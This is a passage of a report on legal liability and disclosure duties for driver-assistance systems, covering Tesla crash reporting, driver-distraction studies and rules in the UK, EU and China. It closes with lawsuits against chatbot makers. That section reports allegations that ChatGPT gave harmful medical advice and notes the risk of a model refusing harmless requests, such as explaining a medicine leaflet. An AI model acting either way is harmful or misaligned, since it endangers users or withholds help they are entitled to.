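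NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, a letter sent to Tesla in September 2025, listed 123 crash reports that may have been late. Whether they broke the rules depends on when Tesla had notice of each crash. NHTSA had preliminary information that communication faults in some cars might have kept the data from reaching the company. If a car sent nothing, the reporting period hadn't started, and a report filed months after the crash could be on time.

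A late report is harder to excuse if the data had reached Tesla's servers and nobody had looked at it, much as Tesla says happened with the Key Largo recording. The order defines notice as information a company has received from any internal or external source, in any form, which on a natural reading includes a file on its own computers. Tesla gave the source of some reports as an "Internal Data Process Review", and NHTSA asked what each employee had done to find those crashes and when the first employee knew of them.

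The agency also wrote that it had received allegations of crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but that Tesla might never have reported to the agency. It asked Tesla for a list of these crashes, including any in arbitration or litigation.

Tesla replied on 21 November to a later version of the request. In its covering letter, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), it asked NHTSA to keep the marked answers secret "in perpetuity". Tesla argued that the answers would show competitors how it finds and investigates incidents, and that bad actors could use them to "smear Tesla's brand for the sake of notoriety". Some confidentiality was justified because the file contained vehicle identification numbers that could identify owners. But the public would most want to read the explanation for the late reports, and Tesla's fear of bad publicity doesn't make that explanation a trade secret.

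NHTSA doesn't seem to have announced a result, so it is unknown whether Tesla broke the order or just had a bad connection.

### What a penalty for late reporting can do

Failing to report on time, fully or truthfully can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the full daily rate, a company reaches the maximum when the delays across its reports total roughly 5,000 days. If all 123 of Tesla's reports broke the rules and formed one series, an average delay of 41 days would reach it.

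NHTSA can fine a company for not reporting a crash without showing that anyone was hurt or that the car was defective or at fault. In a lawsuit, a company is usually penalized for withholding information only after someone has been hurt, found a lawyer and proved that the information existed. The Miami plaintiffs did all of that, and the judge's penalty for the missing recording was still only their costs.

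The penalty can also target disclosure more precisely than damages do. A large verdict like the one in Miami makes a company afraid of crashes, juries and its own files, and it may respond by writing less down. A fine for a missing report penalizes only the failure to file, and the company can avoid it by filing, which takes about two hours of work.

These advantages depend on NHTSA imposing the fines. The maximum fine of $139 million is also smaller than the Miami judgment, though a company that expects to be caught every time may fear the fine more than a verdict it has a good chance of avoiding.

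Crashes that a company never reports are harder for NHTSA to catch than crashes it reports late. The agency could identify the 123 late reports because Tesla had filed them with the month of each crash. NHTSA does look for missing crashes in police reports, news stories and customer complaints, but a complaint helps only if the driver mentions the driver-assistance system. In May 2026, the agency declined to require independent checks of the data companies send. Currently, a company that finds old crashes in its records and reports them is easier to punish than one that never looks.

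## Experiments and surveys on how drivers respond

Crash reports cover only trips that ended in a crash. To learn how drivers behave on other trips, researchers have surveyed owners, filmed volunteers for weeks at a time and compared crash rates. The findings matter in court because a maker's main defence at Level 2 is that it told the driver to supervise, and that defence is fair only if drivers mostly follow the instruction. Recent studies suggest that many drivers supervise less as they get used to a system, but the samples are small, and researchers have not shown that these lapses lead to more crashes overall.

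### What drivers think the car can do

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, concluded from a survey that names such as Autopilot and Super Cruise can give drivers the wrong impression, according to InsideEVs' *IIHS*. In a later IIHS survey, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, as Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022) reported.

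In Tesla's German survey, by contrast, only about 7% of drivers thought the car could drive itself. That survey measured what people believed about the car, while IIHS asked what users were comfortable doing. George McGee's case shows how much a driver's beliefs about the car can differ from what he is comfortable doing.

The IIHS figures also suggest that a system's name alone doesn't explain how relaxed its users are. "Super Cruise" sounds more modest than "Autopilot", and GM's system has a driver-facing camera and a geofence, yet its users were the most relaxed. Hands-free driving may lead people to think the car is in control, or people who want a self-driving car may be more likely to buy one with Super Cruise. A survey can't separate these explanations or show whether the 53% really look away from the road.

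For the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), researchers recruited 90 drivers around Washington, D.C., who had never used a Level 2 system, and briefly trained them on a real one under one of two invented names. Half received materials that called it "AutonoDrive" and emphasised its capabilities and convenience, while the other half learned about it under the other name. The AAA Foundation concluded that information for consumers must be balanced as well as technically accurate, with enough emphasis on the system's limits. Because the AutonoDrive materials combined a bold name with a favourable description, it is hard to tell how much effect the name had on its own.

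That gap also appeared in the Miami case, where an expert for the plaintiffs conceded having no empirical data that the name "Autopilot" confused users. McGee's testimony suggested that videos were another source of confusion. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, he said he had probably watched some online or on Tesla's website, including one of drivers using the car without their hands. A company that worries only about its product names may therefore overlook marketing that influences drivers more.

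The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British government review of 59 academic studies of Level 2 systems, reported that drivers often overestimated what the systems could handle in bad weather or complex traffic. Drivers generally trusted a system more as they became familiar with it. This familiarity may not correct their mistakes, because a driver can go months without encountering a situation in which the system fails.

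### What a month of use does to attention

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab released two field studies in 2024, published in journals in 2025, that followed drivers as they got used to a driver-assistance system. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvo S90s to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each and filmed them. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that drivers are meant to use with at least one hand on the wheel. The researchers measured how often drivers did something that needed their hands and eyes, such as handling a phone, adjusting the dashboard controls or eating. They counted only driving on motorway-type roads at speeds above 25 mph.

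Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups.

| Group | Distracted while driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Distracted while driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
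| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were at first more attentive with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second fortnight they were less attentive with it. Group C was distracted for about a third of its time with the system from the start. The last column is a reason for caution, because group B's 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction shared among ten people. Only two of the table's six comparisons between Pilot Assist and manual driving were statistically significant: group B's in the second fortnight and group C's in the first.

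The groups also had different training. Researchers gave groups A and B an overview that drew largely on Volvo's own scripts and emphasised the system's limits. With group C, they emphasised the benefits and demonstrated the system first. Group C's drivers also drove more than twice as much as either other group and had software that kept steering in more places, so the training may not be what made them careless.

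In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how drivers respond to the car's warnings. They lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people with no experience of Level 2 systems, again for a month. These cars checked attention only by measuring pressure on the steering wheel. A driver who applied too little pressure saw a flashing blue light and a small icon, then heard one tone, then two. If the pressure stayed too low, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot's steering for the rest of the trip.

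Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the cars issued 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. Drivers responded to 98% of them before the first tone.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent, first-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Driver had a hand on the wheel when the alert began | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

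The warnings changed behaviour, but drivers mostly learned to satisfy the warnings. They learned how long they could ignore the wheel before the alerts became noisy, and they let more alerts start but stopped them before that stage. By the fourth week, they were also taking their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended, and they spent more of the time around alerts on things unrelated to driving.

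The alerts were also a poor test of attention, since in 52% of the first-stage cases that researchers could code, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. In 126 cases, drivers dealt with an alert by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. The alerts also drew drivers' eyes to the screen. Drivers looked at the road for 77% of the ten seconds before a first-stage alert and 56% of the time during it.

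Four of the 14 drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them accounted for 12. That driver triggered lockouts at a faster rate than McGee, who had 23 in three months. Lockouts became rarer each week. Mueller and colleagues may be right that lockouts deter the worst misuse, but the decline largely reflects that one driver.

These volunteers were probably better informed than ordinary buyers. They had about 90 minutes of instruction, while most drivers get little or no training on such systems, according to the AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025). They also knew cameras were filming them. But they were new to both the car and the system, so their habits might have settled later. The researchers couldn't code where drivers were looking in about a third of the first-stage alerts, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

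### Weren't drivers distracted anyway?

People used phones at the wheel long before Autopilot, as carmakers can point out in reply. Even *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*, a critical paper on people who use these systems, acknowledges this.

The Volvo drivers were distracted 10% to 19% of the time when driving manually, so the baseline for judging Level 2 drivers should include some distraction.

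The Volvo results suggest that Pilot Assist makes distraction more common once drivers are used to it. Part of the difference may come from where they switch it on, since drivers may choose easy stretches of road both for using the system and for distractions such as eating.

Even a real increase in distraction wouldn't settle an individual case. In their last two weeks, group C's drivers were distracted for 33.7% of their time with Pilot Assist and 18.7% without it. If the system caused the whole difference, it accounts for about 45% of the distracted time with Pilot Assist. On that figure alone, a lawyer couldn't show that the system probably caused a particular lapse. The share for group C's first two weeks is 52%, which is just enough to show that. The plaintiffs in Miami had an easier task because under Florida law they had to show only that the design was a substantial factor.

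### Which safeguards work?

In March 2024 IIHS began rating how well Level 2 systems keep drivers involved. Of the first 14 systems, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). To earn a good rating, according to IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its warnings and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. It must also refuse to run when the driver has turned off automatic emergency braking.

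| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Lets the driver steer too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Good |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |

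No maker did better than Ford on driver monitoring, but Ford's camera failed to detect the phone in the Philadelphia crash. Tesla's poor ratings are consistent with NHTSA's finding that Autopilot had weak controls, though Tesla looks less unusual in the table than in NHTSA's description of it as an "industry outlier".

The ratings are also getting old. In January 2026 the table still listed only the original 14 systems, and the Tesla software IIHS had tested predated the December 2023 recall. IIHS grades each design against a checklist, and the ratings don't measure whether drivers of a well-rated car pay more attention or crash less.

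Drivers who are used to systems that switch off when they steer are less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). Letting drivers steer alongside the system may therefore be important, because a system that switches off discourages them from taking over, even if the manual tells them to be ready to do so.

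There is less evidence on stronger warnings. One of Volvo's updates made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent, with a red icon and pulsing tones. Group C drove after that update and was the most distracted of the three groups. The groups differed in too many ways for this to be a fair test, but the result makes sense because the warnings were only about holding the wheel. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting alerts earlier, escalating them faster, and adapting them to drivers who keep lapsing, but say this needs testing.

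### How people divide the blame

When a supervised car crashes, the driver and the system have often both failed. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) tested how people judge such cases in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*. In three experiments, with 786, 382 and 586 participants, people read about a car that killed a pedestrian, then rated how much each driver, human or machine, was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

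In stories where only one driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian when the other had been steering safely, people blamed a machine about as much as a human. In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to step in, which is closer to a typical Level 2 crash. In the first two experiments, people blamed the machine less than the human in these stories, whichever was the main driver.

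The human's presence seems to have reduced the blame placed on the machine. In the second experiment, participants gave a fully autonomous car an average blame rating of 75.6 for hitting the pedestrian. They gave a car that made the same mistake with a human backup 59.5, about a fifth less. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where the car had to hit either one person or five.

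Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might put too little pressure on makers of shared-control cars, and that federal rules might work better. Their study gives some experimental support to the idea of the moral crumple zone.

The Miami jury put most of the fault on McGee, much as these experiments would suggest, but after three weeks of evidence it also punished Tesla. Participants in the experiments read only a short account of a crash and learned nothing about what the company knew. The experiments are therefore a better guide to first reactions, including those of the press and perhaps of lawyers deciding whether to take a case, than to verdicts after a long trial.

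### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

A system could distract its drivers and still prevent more crashes than it causes. In *Convenience or safety system*, Cicchino (2024) used police reports from 17 states to examine whether a Level 2 system prevented crashes beyond those that automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention already prevent. The study covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017.

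On motorways and similar roads, Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with automatic emergency braking alone. But Cicchino found an even larger gap, 43%, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use the system. Something else, such as the habits of people who pay for the option, therefore probably explains much of the difference. Differences in headlights may have contributed to a similar gap in lane-departure crashes, which was widest after dark. BMWs with the Level 2 system had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

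The study is limited because Cicchino didn't know whether the system was on in any crash, the crash counts were small, and both makers have since replaced these early designs. Cicchino concluded that there is no convincing evidence of a benefit, which doesn't show that the systems have none.

Other research has found similar results, with some exceptions. Cicchino cites a study in which Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions. But another study of GM cars found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between cars with and without Super Cruise. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS (2024)).

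Simpler safety features do much better. Automatic emergency braking halved rear-end crashes in the Nissan study. In March 2026 the Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, published a study of insurance claims for Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 (Claims Journal, *HLDI*, 2026). Cars with automatic emergency braking alone had 13% fewer property damage claims (Axios, *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*, 2026). Tesla and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warn that large verdicts will discourage carmakers from offering safety features. Their warning is therefore more persuasive for emergency braking than for Level 2 steering, whose benefit nobody has clearly measured.

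The possible benefit is also limited because people mostly use these systems on the safest roads. According to Mueller in *Advanced driver assistance*, if cars drove every interstate mile themselves and never crashed, road deaths would fall by at most 17% and injuries by 9%.

Field studies can't fill the gap because deaths are too rare. The US road death rate is 1.10 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the Tesla study would need to be about 7,500 times larger for researchers to expect a single death, and only the manufacturers have data on that scale.

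IIHS researchers compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same cities and found that the taxis had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. They chose Waymo because it voluntarily publishes its mileage. Makers of Level 2 systems could allow a similar comparison by publishing their own mileage, split by type of road.

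## Legal systems that divide responsibility differently

If liability shapes what carmakers build and say, a company should behave differently where it carries more of the responsibility. Comparisons within two companies come close to testing this. Mercedes-Benz has sold one system for which it accepted some responsibility, alongside others that left the driver in charge. Tesla sells much the same software under different names in the United States, Europe and China.

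### Mercedes-Benz and Level 3

In March 2022 Mercedes-Benz said that it would accept blame if a fault in Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, caused a crash. *Mercedes to be Responsible for Crashes Involving Drive Pilot System* (Hope, 2022) reported that no carmaker had made such a commitment before. The promise was narrower than many headlines suggested. WardsAuto's *Mercedes-Benz Takes Legal Responsibility for Its Level 3 Technology* described it as covering crashes caused by technological malfunctions, and lawyers can dispute what counts as a malfunction. In SlashGear's *Mercedes' Self-Driving Roadmap Is Fascinating, But Reckless Driving Could Hold It Back*, Mercedes executive Schäfer agreed that the company was taking a "higher risk" but called liability "another discussion we're going to have".

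Drive Pilot ran only in easy conditions. Its California permit excluded city streets, construction zones and heavy rain or fog, according to the California DMV. Carscoops reported that the system's top speed was 37 mph in the United States and was raised to 59 mph in Germany. A crash at 37 mph involves a little over a quarter of the energy of one at 70 mph, so few of the crashes Mercedes might have had to pay for would have been fatal.

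Tight limits on Drive Pilot may have made it affordable for Mercedes to accept liability. That fits the history better than the idea that accepting liability led Mercedes to set the limits. When Drive Pilot went on sale in Germany in May 2022, the international regulation on such systems capped them at 60 km/h (37 mph), so regulators set the first limit. The cap rose to 130 km/h in 2023, and Mercedes went only to 95, which does look like the company's own caution. But nobody is watching for a Level 3 car's mistakes, so a careful company would limit it even if nobody could sue.

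The limits also made the product hard to sell. American customers paid $2,500 a year, according to Fortune (2024). With a hypothetical 5,000 subscribers, the fees would come to $12.5 million a year, and one award as large as the $129 million in the Miami case would use up more than ten years of them. Mercedes has left Drive Pilot out of the facelifted S-Class. The American version gets a supervised "Level 2++" system instead, while the company works on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, according to WardsAuto. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributed the pause to rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers.

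BMW is also dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year, and Stellantis shelved its own in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said there wasn't enough demand to make Level 3 profitable. None of the three carmakers is known to have blamed liability. Still, customers seem to prefer a system that works on more roads, even if it leaves them responsible, which gives carmakers little commercial reason to accept liability voluntarily.

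Mercedes did better than Tesla at telling drivers about the limits. Owners in California had to watch a video explaining the system before Mercedes would activate it, whereas George McGee never opened his Tesla's manual. Responsibility may explain some of this, because the maker of a Level 3 system needs drivers to know exactly when the system is driving. State regulators probably deserve some credit too, since Schäfer said driver education was a big part of his company's talks with them.

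### One system, two names

In October 2026 Tesla renamed "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe but kept the old name in the United States, according to a dpa report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *„Assisted Driving“: Tesla benennt nach Kritik Assistenzsystem in Europa um*. Tesla had made a similar change in China by May (Electrek, 2026).

In the United States, buyers and shareholders have sued Tesla over its claims and a jury has awarded damages that no European court would match, yet Tesla still uses the name "Full Self-Driving" there, with "(Supervised)" added. In Europe, Tesla needed governments' votes to sell the system across the EU. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that the German transport minister, Steffen Bilger, had called the name "misleading". His ministry said that Tesla itself had offered to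 change it.

Tesla lost no legal protection by changing the name. Bilger said the same agreement kept drivers 100% responsible for driving safely and let the car exceed the speed limit by at most 10%. A modest name helps a maker that wants to blame the driver, because a driver who bought "Assisted Driving" can hardly claim to have expected more. Germany got honest marketing but gave up on shifting responsibility to the maker, which is a separate goal.

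The need for approval also didn't make Tesla careful with its figures. Kirkham and Mannes reported in *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* that, before the agreement, the company had shown regulators safety data it had published itself. According to the slides, cars using the system travelled more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Reuters asked eleven independent researchers to review the method, and ten judged it misleading marketing, according to newmobility.news. A regulator that can refuse approval can more easily get a company to improve a product's name than its safety studies, because a name is easier to judge.

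### Britain's duty of candour

British law sharply distinguishes cars that drive themselves from cars that help a driver. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company of good repute and sound finances that is responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself but must be fit to take over. Insurers pay crash victims under a 2018 law, as CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains.

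The Act makes it a crime for these companies to mislead regulators, because regulators depend on what the companies tell them. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) say that offences such as fraud and corporate manslaughter left gaps, and that "any lack of candour" would undermine the process.

| Offence | Who can commit it | Longest prison sentence |
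|---|---|---|
| Advertising an unauthorised car with a reserved term such as "self-driving" | Any business | 2 years |
| Confusing drivers about whether an unauthorised car can drive itself | Any business | 2 years |
| Giving false safety information to the government, or withholding what it requires | A company responsible for authorised cars, or applying to be | 5 years |
| The same, where somebody then dies or suffers serious injury in the kind of incident the information would have warned of | As above | 14 years |

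Individuals face these penalties too. A company may have to nominate a person responsible for its safety information, and if the company commits an offence, that person is also guilty unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consents to the deception is guilty as well. The law can therefore punish people who would not be affected by a fine that shareholders pay.

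The Act also gives people a reason to answer honestly. If the government formally demands answers, prosecutors generally can't use a person's statement against them, except in a case about lying, withholding information or obstruction. An engineer is therefore safer admitting a mistake than concealing it. The protection applies only in criminal cases against the person who made the statement, so an injured person could still sue the company.

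Earlier economic work suggested that a duty to disclose bad results discourages companies from testing. The British scheme reduces that problem because, unlike the American crash-reporting order, it requires evidence of safety before a car is authorised and lets regulators make companies collect information, not just share it.

The main weakness is that the candour offences don't apply to Level 2 systems. A maker that leaves the driver in charge avoids both the responsibility and the duty of candour, so a company with an advanced but imperfect system has a reason to keep selling it as driver assistance. Only the marketing rules would still apply. From 7 January 2027 businesses may not use eight terms, including "self-driving", "autonomous driving" and "drive itself", to sell unauthorised cars to British drivers, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*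 (2026). The name "Full Self-Driving" would break that rule. "Autopilot" isn't one of the eight terms, so prosecutors would have to rely on the offence of causing confusion.

For that second offence, the marketing part of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires courts to assume that an unauthorised car can't drive itself safely and legally. A company therefore can't defend its advertising by proving that the car is better than regulators think, or by promising, as Tesla did in California, that later software will make the claim true.

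Nobody yet knows whether the threat of prison makes companies more candid. The government can't authorise any car under the Act until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and the statement was still a draft when the consultation closed in September 2026. Pinsent Masons reports that the government intends to implement the Act in 2027.

### China's rules for Level 2

China has concentrated on driver-assistance systems, which Britain's candour rules do not cover. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 that had been running on driver assistance hit a barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three university students died. Xiaomi said the car had warned about the obstacle a few seconds before impact. The next month, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop using phrases such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" to advertise driver assistance.

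A mandatory technical standard followed. The ministry issued a draft in September 2025 amid growing public concern, stating that these systems were not autonomous driving because drivers must stay engaged throughout (Ge, *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation*, 2025). A second draft, in April 2026, included measures to prevent misuse (China Daily, *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems*, 2026). The ministry announced the final version on 2 July 2026, and carmakers must comply from 1 January 2027. The standard covers what the systems must do, how they record data and how users are trained (AutoTechInsight, *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*, 2026). Around 70% of new passenger cars in China have such systems (Hunan Today, *China Issues Mandatory Standard for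 Combined Driver Assistance Systems*, 2026), so the rules will affect many more drivers than Tesla has subscribers.

China finalized its standard about 15 months after the Xiaomi crash, while the NTSB's 2017 request for an American data-recording rule never succeeded. But the public had only one week, 16 to 22 April, to comment on the April draft, and a rule that requires cars to record data doesn't necessarily give a victim's family the right to see it. Chinese courts also don't offer plaintiffs anything like American discovery, so outsiders are unlikely to learn what a company knew before a crash, though they did learn this in the Key Largo case in the US.

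### The EU's answer to missing evidence

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive directly addresses the problem of missing evidence. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes producers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it replaces a directive from 1985, when cars had little software.

The new directive counts software as a product, however the maker supplies it. Under the old directive, lawyers disputed whether a program downloaded over the air was a product. A maker also stays liable for defects it introduces in later updates, and for failing to supply updates the product needs to remain safe. A carmaker that changes its driver monitoring every few months therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the car was fine when it left the factory.

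Most European countries have no equivalent of American discovery, and the directive creates a limited version in three steps.

1. The injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present the material in a form that is easy to understand.
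3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the company has to prove that it wasn't.

In the Miami case, Tesla only had to reimburse costs related to the missing recording, because a harsher penalty required evidence of bad faith. The European directive's presumption depends on the failure to disclose, and the claimant doesn't have to show a bad motive. A company that searches badly therefore runs the same risk as one that hides the file, which gives it a good reason to search well.

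The presumption covers only the defect, so the claimant must still connect the defect to the injury, though the directive allows courts to presume that link too when the damage is typical of the defect. Tesla's best argument in Miami, that McGee might have dropped his phone in any car, would therefore still be available under these rules. A company that never recorded the data would have nothing to withhold. In such cases, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant can rely on another presumption by showing that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

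Under European law, when a defective product and a third party together hurt somebody, the maker owes the victim the full amount and can then try to recover a share from the third party. (The 1985 directive had the same rule.) Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the Miami plaintiffs the whole $129 million in compensation instead of $43 million, if a court had awarded that much. Blaming the driver would have saved Tesla money only if McGee could pay. But the newer directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European awards for death and injury are far smaller. Large carmakers therefore probably face a weaker threat overall than in Florida, even though each step is easier for the victim.

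One provision could discourage openness by requiring courts to consider any recall or other safety intervention when they decide whether a product was defective. A recall doesn't by itself create a presumption of defect, but a maker that thinks about lawsuits before recalling a car still has reason to worry that the recall will be used against it. Rule 407 tries to remove that worry in the United States.

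The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so any effect on carmakers is still ahead.

### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation regulators have instead tried to make disclosure safer. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system where pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report their own mistakes. NASA has no power to punish them, and it removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has that power, agreed not to use the reports for enforcement. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid the penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

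Aviation's reporting system collects near misses, like those Walter Huang had at the barrier, which NHTSA's crash-reporting order leaves out. But offering leniency in exchange for reports suits individuals better than companies. A pilot who admits to misreading an altitude has a licence to protect and no sales to lose, whereas a carmaker that admits its system misses stopped cars may lose customers, whatever a regulator promises.

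American law also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. Factual reports by the agency's investigators are admissible, so the ban mainly keeps the board's analysis and its finding of probable cause away from juries. This lets manufacturers help investigators without the board's conclusions being used against them in a suit over the same accident. The rule covers highway crashes as well, but because it applies only to suits over the accident in the report, Judge Bloom could still rely on a recommendation that the NTSB had made to Tesla after a different crash.

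Critics object that protection can hide wrongdoing, as in an example from aviation. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA, under a voluntary disclosure programme, that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s without mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks. The FAA's supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the planes keep carrying passengers before they had been checked. The public found out the next year, after two FAA inspectors went to Congress, and the agency then proposed a $10.2 million fine.

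The disclosure worked, since the FAA learned about the planes from the airline, but an official too close to the company then failed to insist that it stop flying them. The programme's rules required a company to end a violation once it had found it. Protecting companies that disclose is therefore much safer when the protection depends on a prompt repair and somebody outside the regulator can check. American carmakers already get a good deal of secrecy without having to make a repair in return. Tesla's first reply about the Autopilot recall, for example, was kept secret.

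Britain is borrowing the aviation model for self-driving cars. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, inspectors will look for the causes of incidents without assigning blame, and anyone who leaks what they collect can go to prison for up to two years. Their reports may still include findings from which a reader could infer blame, and the Act lets ministers decide whether courts can use the reports. APIL, a British association of injury lawyers, supports no-blame investigations but wants the factual findings to be available in civil cases. That would resemble the American division between an investigator's facts and the board's opinions. Some companies might say less if they expected their answers to reach a courtroom, but inspectors can compel answers, and anyone who knowingly gives a false one can also go to prison for up to two years. The loss of candour would probably be small compared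 with what injured people would gain from access to the findings.

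## Lawsuits against makers of general-purpose AI

Companies that make chatbots and AI agents, which carry out computer tasks such as running commands or editing files, rely on users to supervise their products, much as carmakers do with Level 2 systems. Developers tell users to check the output while advertising systems that seem good enough not to need checking. Users, bereaved families and state governments have filed dozens of lawsuits, most of them against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. As far as is known, no jury has decided one yet, so the cases show more about how companies defend themselves than about which defences courts will accept.

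### What developers tell users

OpenAI's terms, as quoted by TechSpot, require ChatGPT users not to "rely on output as a sole source of truth or factual information". OpenAI also forbids users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm. The first clause doesn't mention any specific danger. Judge Bloom treated Tesla's on-screen messages as closer to instructions than warnings because they had the same weakness.

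Some makers of general-purpose AI promote their products confidently. In lawsuits filed in October 2026, eight state attorneys general accused OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic changed that default for most subscribers and wrote in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that its newer models were "more practical to leave running for hours on large tasks". Anthropic did at least change the safeguard along with the claim, replacing most of the user's approvals with an automatic check.

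A chatbot that is right 98 times out of 100 can be reliable and still need checking, so calling it reliable and telling users to check its answers contradict each other less plainly than Tesla's video and manual did. But a user who has checked 50 correct answers in a row has little reason to check the next one.

Chatbots also have no operational design domain. Tesla could list the roads Autopilot was meant for, but people ask ChatGPT about anything. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that it designed a schedule for tapering the medicine that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The closest equivalent to a geofence is training the model to refuse certain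 requests. This is harder to get right than a map, because a model that refuses to write a dangerous dosing schedule might also refuse to explain a medicine's leaflet.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability law applies to products, so a developer could avoid much of it by showing that it sells a service or publishes speech. The EU's new directive settles the first point by counting software as a product, while American courts have to decide case by case whether it is one.

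The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case against the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the app's chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on either point.

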